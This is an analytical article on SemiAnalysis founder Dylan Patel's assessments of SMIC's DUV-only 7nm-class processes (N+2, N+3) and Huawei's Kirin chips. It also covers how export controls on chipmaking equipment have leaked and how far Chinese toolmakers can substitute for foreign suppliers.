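# Dylan Patel on SMIC's 7nm and 5nm chipmaking and China's fab buildout

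## Dylan Patel, SMIC and the Huawei phone chip of 2023

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Dylan Patel is the founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries. In July 2022 the firm reported that SMIC was shipping 7nm-generation chips, which US export controls were supposed to keep it from making. Patel and colleagues have since published estimates of how good SMIC's processes are, how much it can produce and how many AI processors China can get from it. SMIC discloses little about its most advanced work, so outsiders rely on finished chips, equipment sales and people in the industry for information.

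### Patel's firm and its interests

Patel has no degree in semiconductors. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast interview, he described growing up in a family motel, moderating hardware forums from age 12 and working for two years as a quantitative analyst at a small risk firm. SemiAnalysis began as a blog in 2020. Patel then went to more than 40 conferences a year for several years to learn what research papers leave out, and the firm uses the same method. He explained that papers describe what engineers are trying out, but not what factories use today, which company supplies which, or what a chemical costs, so "you just ask people". The firm now has about 90 staff, including many engineers and many former hedge fund employees.

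SemiAnalysis says more than 318,000 people subscribe to its free newsletter. A minority of subscribers pay $500 a year for the full version. The firm's *Careers* page lists its other products as data models that track, for example, AI chip shipments, stock-market research for investors, and consulting. The buyers include hedge funds, private equity firms, the largest cloud companies and government agencies. Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor*, an article on a brokerage's site and not a very strong source, reports that the firm expected revenue above $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million a year before.

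Both of the firm's long articles on SMIC's phone chips, from 2023 and 2026, are labeled "paid", and only clients get the detailed models. So an outside reader can often see a conclusion and some of the inputs but not rerun the calculation.

The firm's sources vary in quality. Some information comes from company accounts and suppliers' earnings calls, some from monitoring factories and datacenters (the firm's datacenter articles have used satellite photographs), and some from contacts whom outsiders cannot question. For its 2022 and 2023 articles on SMIC, the firm relied on TechInsights, a company with laboratories in Ottawa that takes chips apart and images them. It has only recently added physical measurements of its own, and its laboratory in Oregon published a first report in June 2026. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) examined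 a later Huawei phone chip. The report also includes an advertisement for custom teardowns and criticism of TechInsights' investment record, which is best read as a competitor's view.

A reader should know about several other interests:

- Longport names Nvidia among the kinds of company that buy the firm's research. Nvidia competes with Huawei in AI chips, and US rules limit what it can sell in China.
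- Cloud and AI companies have contributed more than $50 million of hardware to the firm's public benchmark, by Patel's figure in the Sequoia interview.
- In 2026 the firm entered a research partnership with the fund manager Tema ETFs, with a suite of funds planned, according to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*.
- Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026) records a July 2026 filing by a fund bearing the firm's name, under exemptions that private investment funds use.

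In a 2026 profile in The Information, Abram Brown described Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing. Brown also recounted Patel's claim that Nvidia temporarily barred him from its events after he published some of its conference material early.

SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies* restrict staff trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities, and the firm issues no buy or sell ratings. It is not a member of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, though it says its research practices meet FINRA standards. The commercial interests around SMIC differ. Toolmakers want to keep selling to China, investors bet on both sides of that trade, and a dramatic finding about Huawei is good for any newsletter. None of this makes a given number wrong, but it is a reason to give laboratory measurements more weight than tips from sources in China.

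### Wafers, nodes and the missing machines

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are 300 mm across in modern factories ("fabs"). The fab builds many copies of the same circuit on each wafer, then cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is one chip before packaging. The circuit is patterned by lithography, in which a machine projects the image of a patterned plate, the mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. A chemical developer washes away part of the coating, and other machines etch or deposit material through the gaps. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times to build the circuit in layers.

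A node name, such as 7nm or 5nm, labels a generation of chipmaking technology. The number once corresponded to a real dimension but no longer does. A smaller number still roughly means more transistors in the same area and less power for the same work, but one company's 7nm may differ from another's. To compare nodes, engineers count transistors per square millimetre or measure the pitch, which is the distance from one line to the next.

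Shorter wavelengths of light make finer patterns easier to print. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines discussed here use light at 193 nm, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light at 13.5 nm. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and SMIC has none. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites industry sources who said that ASML had been poised to ship EUV machines to China and that SMIC planned to develop an EUV process with European laboratories. In early 2020 the Trump administration reportedly reached an informal agreement with the Dutch government, which then withheld the export licence.

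EUV is not strictly necessary for 7nm, though. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that leads the industry, was mass-producing 7nm chips by 2018 using DUV alone. So the Dutch refusal made it much harder to advance beyond 7nm, but 7nm itself was still achievable.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department placed Huawei on the Entity List, its register of organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. During 2020 it extended the controls to chips that foreign companies made with US technology, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. This badly damaged Huawei's phone business. CSIS notes that the company sold 240 million phones in 2019 and early in 2023 was hoping to sell 30 million.

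The US Department of Commerce added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December 2020. The department's *Commerce Adds China's SMIC to the Entity List* (2020) cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and the Chinese military industry. *SMIC, 60 More Entities Added to the Entity List* (2020), a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker, explains that the listing set a "presumption of denial" for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm or below. An exporter of such an item could expect a refusal unless it made a strong case. However, very little chipmaking equipment is unique to one generation, and CSIS concluded that the listing definitively blocked almost nothing except EUV.

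The rules of 7 October 2022 went further and covered the whole country instead of named firms. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave the purpose as restricting China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips with military uses. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists the thresholds:

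| Type of chip | What the October 2022 rules targeted |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | Non-planar transistors at 16nm or 14nm, or below |
| DRAM (working memory) | 18nm half-pitch or less |
| NAND flash (storage) | 128 layers or more |

The rules also stopped Americans from supporting such production without a licence. CSIS thought the administration hoped to push Chinese fabs back to a level before 14nm by cutting off spare parts, software updates and advice as well as machines.

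### The mining chip of 2022

SMIC had already passed that line by then. On 20 July 2022, SemiAnalysis published *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, which publicised a discovery by TechInsights, which had bought a cryptocurrency-mining chip on the open market and examined it. The chip was small, at 19.3 mm². Its designer, MinerVa, put 120 of the chips on each board and three boards in each machine, and dated production to July 2021. Early images suggested that SMIC's process was a close copy of TSMC's 7nm process.

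SemiAnalysis ranked SMIC as the world's most advanced foundry after TSMC and Samsung. That was fair if foundries are judged narrowly, by the chips their outside customers sell. Intel was making chips of the same class for itself, but no outside customer was selling any that Intel had made, and the best process a Western foundry offered was GlobalFoundries' 12nm.

Mining chips are relatively easy to make. They are small, and a stray defect usually ruins only one die, so less of the wafer is lost. CSIS points out that they are also simpler to manufacture because they lack the dense blocks of on-chip memory (SRAM) that phone processors need. SMIC's mining chip therefore showed that the company had a 7nm process, but not that it could make more demanding chips with it. SemiAnalysis expected that it could in time, and saw no obstacle to very large volumes, since nearly all the equipment for SMIC's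 14nm line also works at 7nm. But it wrote that "SMIC likely cannot develop beyond 7nm without EUV."

In 2022 SemiAnalysis called the mining chip's process N+2, but in 2026 the firm's own laboratory team, looking back at the same article, called it N+1. CSIS also calls it N+1. That label is better because TechInsights found that the process behind Huawei's phone chip had smaller cells than SMIC's N+1, and designated it N+2 for that reason.

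### The Kirin 9000S

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, during a visit to China by the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The phone had a 5G processor, the Kirin 9000S, designed by Huawei's HiSilicon subsidiary. Huawei had stockpiled chips before the controls took hold, so the processor could have been an old TSMC part, but TechInsights ruled this out. Its Ottawa offices received a phone within a week of the model going on sale. Hutcheson recounts in *Huawei Strikes Back* that the team removed the chip's packaging and found a newly manufactured die with features characteristic of SMIC's process.

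Two weeks after the launch, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) called N+2 "a true 7nm process in terms of density" in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*. They said its individual pitches differed from those of TSMC's 2018 process but put the two in the same class. They judged SMIC to be "at worst only a handful years behind TSMC" and arguably a few years at most behind Intel and Samsung. They dismissed a rumour that only 10% of the chips worked.

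Later measurements support the density claim, at least for logic. In 2026, STEEL Team and colleagues published figures that put the height of N+2's standard cell at 252 nm and imply a spacing of about 63 nm between transistor gates. Assuming similar cell layouts, scaling down from the density they report for SMIC's next process gives N+2 roughly 93 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with the usual figure of about 91 million for TSMC's original 7nm. They also found that N+2's memory cells were unusually large for a 7nm-class process, which the 2023 verdict had missed.

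Patel and colleagues compared the performance of SMIC's and Samsung's processes using the A510, a small processor core that Huawei licensed from the British designer Arm for the Kirin 9000S. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 contains the same core, made on Samsung's 4LPX, nominally a 4nm process and so a generation or more ahead of SMIC's. Because the core is the same, a difference in speed or power should come mostly from the manufacturing. They found speed and power effectively equal on the two chips' A510 cores, and called this the most shocking finding of all.

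The result is less shocking on a second look, because the A510 is the low-power core that handles a phone's light work, and its results depend on the clock speed, voltage and cache that each company chose as well as on the transistors. Samsung's 4LPX was also a troubled 4nm process, so matching it is weak evidence of how far SMIC was from TSMC. Patel and colleagues attributed part of the result to 4LPX's poor yield, and noted that phones with the Qualcomm chip could differ from one another by upwards of 10% once hot.

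They judged the whole chip to be on par with "1 to 2-year-old" Qualcomm chips, naming the Snapdragon 888 and the 8 Gen 1. Those came out in December 2020 and late 2021, so two to three years is more accurate. The radio technology impressed them more, because the modem matched Qualcomm's best and the surrounding radio chips came from Chinese companies, which many had thought incapable of making them.

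TechInsights reached a similar conclusion in less excited language. Hutcheson put the device two to two-and-a-half generations behind Apple and Samsung. A generation takes two years or a little more, so that roughly matches Patel's handful of years. Hutcheson was also surprised at how many people had thought 7nm without EUV was impossible or uneconomical, when TSMC had done it in 2018.

The main disagreement was over what the phone meant for policy. Patel and his colleagues opened their article by declaring it "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing", under the stronger subtitle "US Sanctions Have Failed". They also pointed out that Chinese companies were importing billions of dollars of chipmaking equipment and had bought hundreds of thousands of AI processors that Nvidia had adjusted to fit the rules. They thought controls could work, but objected to where Washington had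 set the thresholds and how weakly it enforced them. The article ends with a list of twenty further restrictions, none of which they formally endorsed, and the opinion that decisive action could still halt China's chip industry.

CSIS agreed that the phone was a genuine breakthrough and that the October 2022 limits on how Chinese firms could use imported equipment were not working as intended. But it argued that missing some of their aims did not show that the controls were strategically useless. Its best evidence was that SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, so much of the development came before the October 2022 rules, and that the Dutch and Japanese governments had only recently tightened their own. CSIS's sources also said that Washington had typically refused licences for SMIC's most advanced facilities since August 2021, which is hard to reconcile with Patel's description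 of "effectively no bans".

CSIS has the better argument if only the phone is considered. The chip launched in August 2023, so it was mostly a test of the 2020 rules, which had plainly failed to hold SMIC at 10nm. A fairer test of the later rules would be whether SMIC could move past N+2 under them. Patel and colleagues expected it to, and forecast a "true 5nm" Huawei chip for 2025 or 2026. Fourteen months earlier, SemiAnalysis had thought SMIC would probably get stuck at 7nm.

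## How SMIC makes 7nm-class chips without EUV, and how close it is to 5nm

SMIC's progress since 2021 has depended on multipatterning, which makes lines closer together than a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC used it for its first 7nm process, and SMIC uses it for its N+1, N+2 and N+3 processes. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2023 that SMIC would also reach 5nm with it. The Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip from late 2025, is the first known chip made on N+3, and its measured dimensions can be used to test that prediction.

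### Printing lines finer than one exposure allows

A short formula gives the finest set of parallel lines that a lithography machine can print:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the pitch. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. In air it cannot exceed 1, but immersion machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the mask, the light-sensitive coating and the angle of illumination. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but for dense lines in a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25, because the lens would then capture too little of the diffracted light to form an image.

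For DUV light, 193 nm divided by 1.35 is 143 nm. At the minimum k1 of 0.25, the half-pitch would be about 36 nm and the pitch about 71 nm. Factories need some margin, and a k1 of 0.28 gives a half-pitch of 40 nm, so the practical limit for one exposure is a pitch of about 80 nm. With the same k1 of 0.28, EUV light and an aperture of 0.33 give a pitch of 23 nm, though factories use EUV for wider pitches than that.

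To get from 80 nm to 40 nm, a fab can use self-aligned double patterning (SADP):

1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at an 80 nm pitch.
2. A deposition machine coats the mandrels and the gaps between them with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall, or spacer, on each side of every mandrel.
4. A further etch removes the mandrels. Two walls now stand where there was one printed line, so the pitch is 40 nm.
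5. The walls serve as a stencil for etching the layer underneath.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats steps 2 to 4 with the walls as new mandrels, which reduces the pitch to a quarter of the original. The thickness of the film sets where the new lines fall, so the fab doesn't have to align a second exposure between the lines of the first. It still has to align later exposures, because the walls form closed loops around the mandrels and extra masks are needed to cut them into separate wires. Those cuts must land within a few nanometres of the right place, and any misplacement is called overlay error. Uneven mandrels or film also produce uneven gaps.

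At SemiAnalysis's laboratory, STEEL Team and colleagues found pitches in N+3 that fit each of these methods. The fins are thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the transistors' current. M0 is the lowest wiring layer, with M1, M2 and so on above it.

| Part of N+3 | Measured pitch | Likely method | Pitch the machine prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | One exposure | 80–82 nm |
| M2 | 40 nm | Double patterning | 80 nm |
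| M1 | 38 nm | Double patterning | 76 nm |
| M0 | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning | 130 nm |
| Fins | about 32 nm | Quadruple patterning | 128 nm |

A finished chip does not directly show how the fab made its lines, so the methods are inferred. The inference for M0 is strong because its pitch is tighter than about 36 nm, which is half of the 71 nm floor and the limit for one round of doubling. The method for the fins was harder to infer. In the processor cores, the distance between neighbouring pairs of fins alternated between 78 and 88 nm, which could also have come from an unusual scheme with two different starting pitches. A nearby block of memory had a more complex fin pattern, and a single 128 nm starting pattern explained both patterns.

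N+2's M0 pitch was about 40 nm, wide enough for double patterning. Moving that layer to quadruple patterning added masks, cost and chances for error.

### The 2023 case for 5nm

In September 2023, Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC could reach more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre with high yields and no EUV. They thought ASML's 1980i series immersion machines aligned successive exposures well enough for this. They called the future process N+3 and put "5nm" in quotation marks beside it.

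They estimated that doing without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Since lithography makes up about 30% of the cost of processing a 5nm wafer, they concluded that the whole process would cost about 20% more than a 5nm process with EUV, before any loss of yield. They considered that affordable given Chinese subsidies.

Multiplying the inputs gives 16.5% to 18%, so they rounded up a little. More importantly, they accepted that yield would probably fall but put no number on it, and lower yield can easily add more to the cost of a chip than the extra processing does. If a wafer costs 18% more and the share of working dies drops from 80% to 60%, each working chip costs 57% more. They also didn't say whether "lithography" included the added deposition, etching and cleaning. If it covered only the exposures, the estimate is too low. The extra steps also tie up machines, so the same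 fab finishes fewer wafers a month, which is a serious drawback for a company that cannot freely buy more machines.

They assumed the restrictions would stay the same when they forecast a "true 5nm" chip by 2026, but the US government tightened them a month later and again in December 2024. If no such chip appears by then, that would not prove the engineering argument wrong.

### What the Kirin 9030 shows

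TechInsights identified SMIC's N+3 process first. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) described N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm technology, but "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) said N+3's performance was approaching 5nm class. Both can be true because scaling refers to dimensions, not performance, but only TechInsights' customers can see the measurements.

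SemiAnalysis published many more numbers in June 2026. STEEL Team and colleagues cut thin slices through the logic and memory of a Kirin 9030 and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope. They did the same with the Helio G99, a chip for cheap phones that MediaTek designed and TSMC made on N6, its refinement of 7nm. N6 is a sensible reference because it is in the same class as N+3, but TSMC can buy any machine it wants, including EUV tools.

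| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

The densities are for standard cells, the small ready-made blocks designers use to build logic. The calculation weights a simple logic gate at 60% and a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, at 40%. A real chip is less dense because it also needs space for wiring, analogue circuits and gaps.

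Since the gate pitches are equal, SMIC's whole 5% lead comes from the 12 nm difference in cell height (240 divided by 228 is 1.053). The team took only a handful of slices and warned that its smallest measurements were approximate. On N6, for example, it measured about 43 nm on a wiring layer with a nominal pitch of about 40 nm, which it attributed to sparse wiring in that spot. Given this margin of error, the safest conclusion is that N+3 matches N6.

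SMIC reached this density partly through finer lines and partly through cell design:

- Each transistor has two fins, where early processes of this type had three or four. This makes the cell shorter but weakens the current.
- The electrical contact to the gate sits directly above the working part of the transistor, which saves the space beside it. TSMC's N6 doesn't do this.
- Neighbouring cells have one isolating gap between them where older designs had two. This saves width, but each transistor's behaviour then depends more on its neighbours.

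TSMC also offers N6 customers a faster three-fin cell for the parts of a chip that limit its speed. The team found only two-fin cells in the Kirin, so Huawei's designers may have had fewer ways to gain speed by using more area. Some of SMIC's workmanship is good. Its fins are taller and narrower than TSMC's (about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8), which gives the gate better control of the current. The M0 trenches look worse, narrowing towards the bottom more than the trenches in the layers above.

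The efficiency gap is much larger than you would expect from the density figures. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work at 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does at 4.5 watts, or more than five times as much per watt. This is partly because Apple uses newer TSMC processes and designs better cores. Apple's M1 from 2020 is a more useful comparison, because TSMC made it on its original 5nm process. Its fast core is 57% faster than Huawei's at a similar 4.5 watts. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, mostly because of its design, and runs at a 16% higher clock speed. That 16% probably understates TSMC's advantage, since Apple's core also has more circuitry to power.

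SemiAnalysis's headline made a different comparison, between the M0 pitch of N+3 (32.5 nm) and that of Intel's Panther Lake processors (36 nm), which are made on Intel's new 18A process. N+3 has the tighter M0 pitch but is 38% less dense than 18A's densest cells. M0 only connects transistors inside a cell. 18A supports a 32 nm pitch too, but Panther Lake uses a looser one because it relies heavily on high-performance cells. Intel has also moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which leaves the front for signal wires, so they don't need to be so tightly spaced. techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* misread the comparison and credited the Kirin with 10% higher transistor density than Panther Lake.

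The 2023 forecast was right about the date and the name but wrong about the density. N+3 arrived in 2025 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, 13% short of 130 million. N+2 had roughly 93 million, so SMIC has made a little over half the increase needed to reach 130 million. SemiAnalysis's more cautious view from 2022, that SMIC probably couldn't get beyond 7nm without EUV, has held up better so far, because N+3 is still a 7nm-class process, though a very good one.

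### What could follow N+3

SemiAnalysis has also estimated how much further SMIC could go with its current kind of equipment. It uses the names N+4 and N+5 for theoretical processes that have no launch dates.

For N+4, STEEL Team assumed a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm. Scaling N+3's density by the smaller cell area gives 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's first 5nm process. SMIC would have to fit four M0 wires between a cell's power rails, down from five, and move the two types of transistor in each cell closer together. M2 would shrink to about 35 nm, just under the limit for double patterning, so that layer would need quadruple patterning too. M1 would probably also need it, unless SMIC accepted fewer M1 wires per gate. The team thought each change was plausible alone but expected the combination to take longer, cost more and leave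 less room for error than the step from N+2 to N+3.

This means the 2023 argument still partly holds. A DUV-only process with 5nm density still looks physically possible, but it takes one more generation than Patel and colleagues expected, and density alone would not give SMIC TSMC's yields or efficiency.

The N+5 estimate is more speculative. It puts the cell height at 170 nm, the gate pitch at 53 nm and the density at 163.6 million, similar to the high-performance cells of Intel's 18A. SMIC would need to move power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. That would allow wider pitches on the front, but SMIC would have to learn to thin wafers and align patterns on both sides. The team did not expect the result to compete on cost.

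### LogicFolding and the Kirin 9050

Huawei has meanwhile started stacking dies. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, described a method called LogicFolding that splits circuits between two stacked layers of transistors. Much of a modern processor's delay and energy use comes from sending signals along its wires, and a vertical connection can replace a long horizontal one. In a representative core, folding cut wire length by about 30% and more than halved the number of buffers that distribute the clock signal.

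Huawei reported raising transistor density from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre without a new process. Neither number is comparable with the SemiAnalysis figures above, because Huawei calculates density by dividing two transistors by the gate pitch times the cell height. That formula gives 154 million for N+3's measured cells, so Huawei's 155 million and SemiAnalysis's 113.4 million are for the same process. The 238 million also counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. The average per layer is 119 million, which is lower than the earlier 155 million. STEEL Team and colleagues calculated that AMD's forthcoming MI450X accelerator would reach 460 million in 2026 by the same counting method, while Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million.

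The first chip to use the method, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in September 2026, and teardowns confirm the stacking. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the Chinese hardware channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice one open. It contains two dies with their wiring layers facing each other, joined copper to copper. According to Geekerwan, SMIC makes the computing die on N+3 and the other, which holds cache memory and input/output circuits, on the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Die photographs from the analyst Kurnal, described in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), show two dies of about 121 mm² each, for a total of about 241 mm² of silicon, against roughly 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030.

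How much logic Huawei has folded is less clear. In the fastest core, most of the calculating circuits are on the upper die and the caches are directly below them. AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die, and Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, noted that the Kirin's lower die is mostly cache and input/output. Huawei's connections are far denser than AMD's, though. 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026) relayed Huawei's count of more than 50 million bonds, about what a grid at Huawei's stated spacing of 1.5 micrometres would give over a die of this size. Only about 5 million carry signals. Huawei had said that this first version folds only selected critical paths, and the chip mostly puts memory under logic, so the term "logic stacking" overstates what it does.

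It works, however. 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) summarises Geekerwan's tests, in which the processor cores used over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at the same clock speed. This is believable because Huawei says it lowered the core voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so that change alone would save about a third.

| Geekbench 7 score | One core | All cores |
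|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 1,596 | 6,802 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Apple A17 Pro (2023) | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Apple A19 Pro (2025) | 3,421 | 10,099 |

Huawei's software limited the clock speed during the test, and 快科技 estimated that the chip's true performance was 10% to 15% higher. Even with that increase, its single-core score would be only about 60% of the A19 Pro's. IT之家 reported that the investment research firm Bernstein put Huawei about three years behind Apple, down from four. The multi-core score is consistent with that estimate, since the Kirin beats the A17 Pro, but the single-core score implies a larger gap.

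Stacking can lower yield. A Taiwanese professor quoted by techsoda said Huawei bonds whole wafers together before cutting them, and the two dies' identical size is consistent with this. A working die can therefore be bonded to a broken one. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 64% of the pairs would, unless spare circuits made up for some defects. Huawei claims a bonding yield near 100%, but that figure doesn't include faults in the dies.

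The Kirin 9050, Huawei's newest phone chip, therefore improves on N+3 without replacing it and is still not a 5nm chip. He's roadmap doesn't bring LogicFolding to Huawei's Ascend AI processors until around 2030, with the Ascend 990.

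## Where the tools come from: foreign suppliers, Huawei's fabs and Chinese toolmakers

SMIC makes these chips largely on imported machines. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, Patel said that all of China's 7nm and 14nm capacity still used ASML's DUV lithography machines, or scanners. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the US and Tokyo Electron in Japan are major suppliers of machines for the other steps. Export controls are meant to keep advanced Chinese fabs from expanding with such machines, and Patel has been listing ways around the controls since January 2023.

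### Why the controls leak

A chipmaker could plausibly buy most of the deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement tools used at 7nm, and even at 5nm, for a 28nm line, which the rules allow. In 2023 Patel and colleagues accused SMIC of ordering tools for 28nm and using them for 7nm, but they gave no evidence about particular machines. A licence that depends on the buyer's declared use is weak even if the buyer is honest, because a fab can change its plans after the machine arrives.

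Lithography has stricter limits, which the US Commerce Department sets by overlay accuracy, as ChinaTalk's *Lithography* explains. The Dutch government restricted two of ASML's newer immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*. But the older NXT:1980 series stayed available, and TSMC had used the first model in that series to make more than 100,000 7nm wafers a month.

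Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, thought the US rules of October 2023 were partly meant to stop China from using older immersion scanners for advanced chips. But the South China Morning Post reported that ASML's chief executive had told analysts the rules would cover the NXT:1980Di only when a customer used it for advanced manufacturing. The control therefore again depended on the use a customer declared. Two years later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, wrote that even some SMIC sites could still receive NXT:1980 scanners.

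In SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* (January 2023), Patel argued that even a full ban on immersion scanners would leave a gap. He applied the resolution formula to dry scanners, which use the same 193 nm light but have a numerical aperture of 0.93. With quadruple patterning, a fab can start from a 160 nm pitch to reach the 40 nm pitch of TSMC's 7nm process. Printing the 160 nm pitch requires a k1 of 0.385 (80 × 0.93 ÷ 193), which is above the floor of 0.25. The arithmetic is right, but the fab must also align later exposures accurately, and Patel did not say how precise that alignment would have to be.

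Other points in the same article have proved more accurate. SMIC already had more than 100 DUV machines, which it could move from older work to 7nm, so a ban on new sales would not be enough. Those machines needed parts and servicing from ASML, Nikon or Canon. They also needed photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, and a few Japanese companies supplied nearly all of it. As Patel understood it, the agreement that the US, Japan and the Netherlands had just reached covered neither servicing nor photoresist.

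The rules also depended on where a company built its tools. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Lam, for example, could not send a certain etching chamber to China from the US. Lam could legally send the same chamber from its Malaysian factory, even to a fab on the Entity List, if no American helped make, sell, install or service it. They said Applied Materials and KLA did the same through Singapore.

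Chinese buyers also benefit when allied governments are slow to match US export controls. The US routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its controls because their governments have their own, but Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the matching rules often arrive six months later or never. Chinese fabs use the time to order years' worth of equipment. Japan and the Netherlands also had no matching rules on re-exports, so a restricted tool could reach China through a third country.

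### Huawei's fabs and their neighbours

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* described two SMIC buildings joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One building worked on advanced chips and was on the Entity List, while the other could import equipment because it ran only older processes. Patel and colleagues considered them a single fab.

The bridge allows wafers to move between the buildings, but it doesn't prove that they do. It could also explain why CSIS and Patel disagree over licences. Washington could have refused tools for SMIC's most advanced sites while the same tools were installed next door.

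Patel and colleagues found similar pairs in satellite photographs. Pengjin, a start-up working on gallium nitride chips that was not on the Entity List, was building across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced logic that was on it. Another new fab, Pensun, stood next to SMIC. Patel and colleagues described Pengjin as part of a network of companies that Huawei controls, which extends from materials and equipment to memory and processors. Many of these companies were not on the Entity List, and Huawei could set up new ones faster than the Commerce Department could add them.

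They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, 27% more than in 2023 and up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and more than half of the equipment came from US companies. The estimate comes from the firm's own model and is hard to check. Their 2025 article put Huawei's purchases at more than $9 billion without stating a period, but the earlier figures imply about $13 billion for 2023 and 2024 alone.

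They also calculated that Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT would together rank second, behind TSMC. The combined total is useful for measuring how much equipment reaches China's advanced fabs, but the three are separate companies without a common plan. American Affairs reported in 2026 that SMIC had come under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs, and that other Chinese chip companies were wary of Huawei's growing dominance.

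Knowledge of how to use the tools is also spreading. STEEL Team and colleagues reported in June 2026 that SMIC was licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to HLMC, part of the Hua Hong group, at the government's direction rather than by choice. TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) had relayed in March that Hua Hong would join SMIC in making 7nm chips. Restrictions on SMIC alone will limit China's chipmaking less if a second foundry can run the same processes.

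### What Chinese toolmakers can replace

Patel and colleagues sorted equipment into easy, medium and hard to replace. Their easy example was tools for etching copper or insulating layers, where a Chinese supplier was ready to take over. They put cryogenic etching, which uses very low temperatures to cut the deep holes in flash memory, at the harder end. Only Lam and Tokyo Electron could supply the tools for it. China still imported even the easy tools in huge volumes.

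China's spending on chipmaking equipment gives local suppliers a large market. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that this spending will be $44.3 billion in 2026 and $60.7 billion in 2028. It also reports that the flash memory maker YMTC, which once got about half of its equipment from US suppliers, is moving to fabs with mostly Chinese tools. But memory and 7nm logic need different tools, and SMIC does not publish a list of its 7nm suppliers. The share of Chinese tools across all of China's fabs would therefore be a poor guide to the share on SMIC's advanced lines.

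Naura sells deposition, etching and cleaning machines. Chinese fabs have bought many more domestic tools for these steps since the controls began, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The share of SMIC's 7nm work done on Naura's machines is not public. The study also describes an article in which Chinese academics and executives, including some from Naura, suggested a target for the coming years of building a 7nm line entirely from Chinese equipment and beginning trial operation. The target implies that they do not think Chinese toolmakers can equip every step yet.

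AMEC, based in Shanghai, specialises in etching. Patel and colleagues expected it to win the market for etching copper and insulators whatever Western governments did, because the Chinese government subsidises domestic tools and pushes fabs to buy them. Cryogenic etching was the clearest gap in 2024, but it matters more for flash memory than for SMIC's processors.

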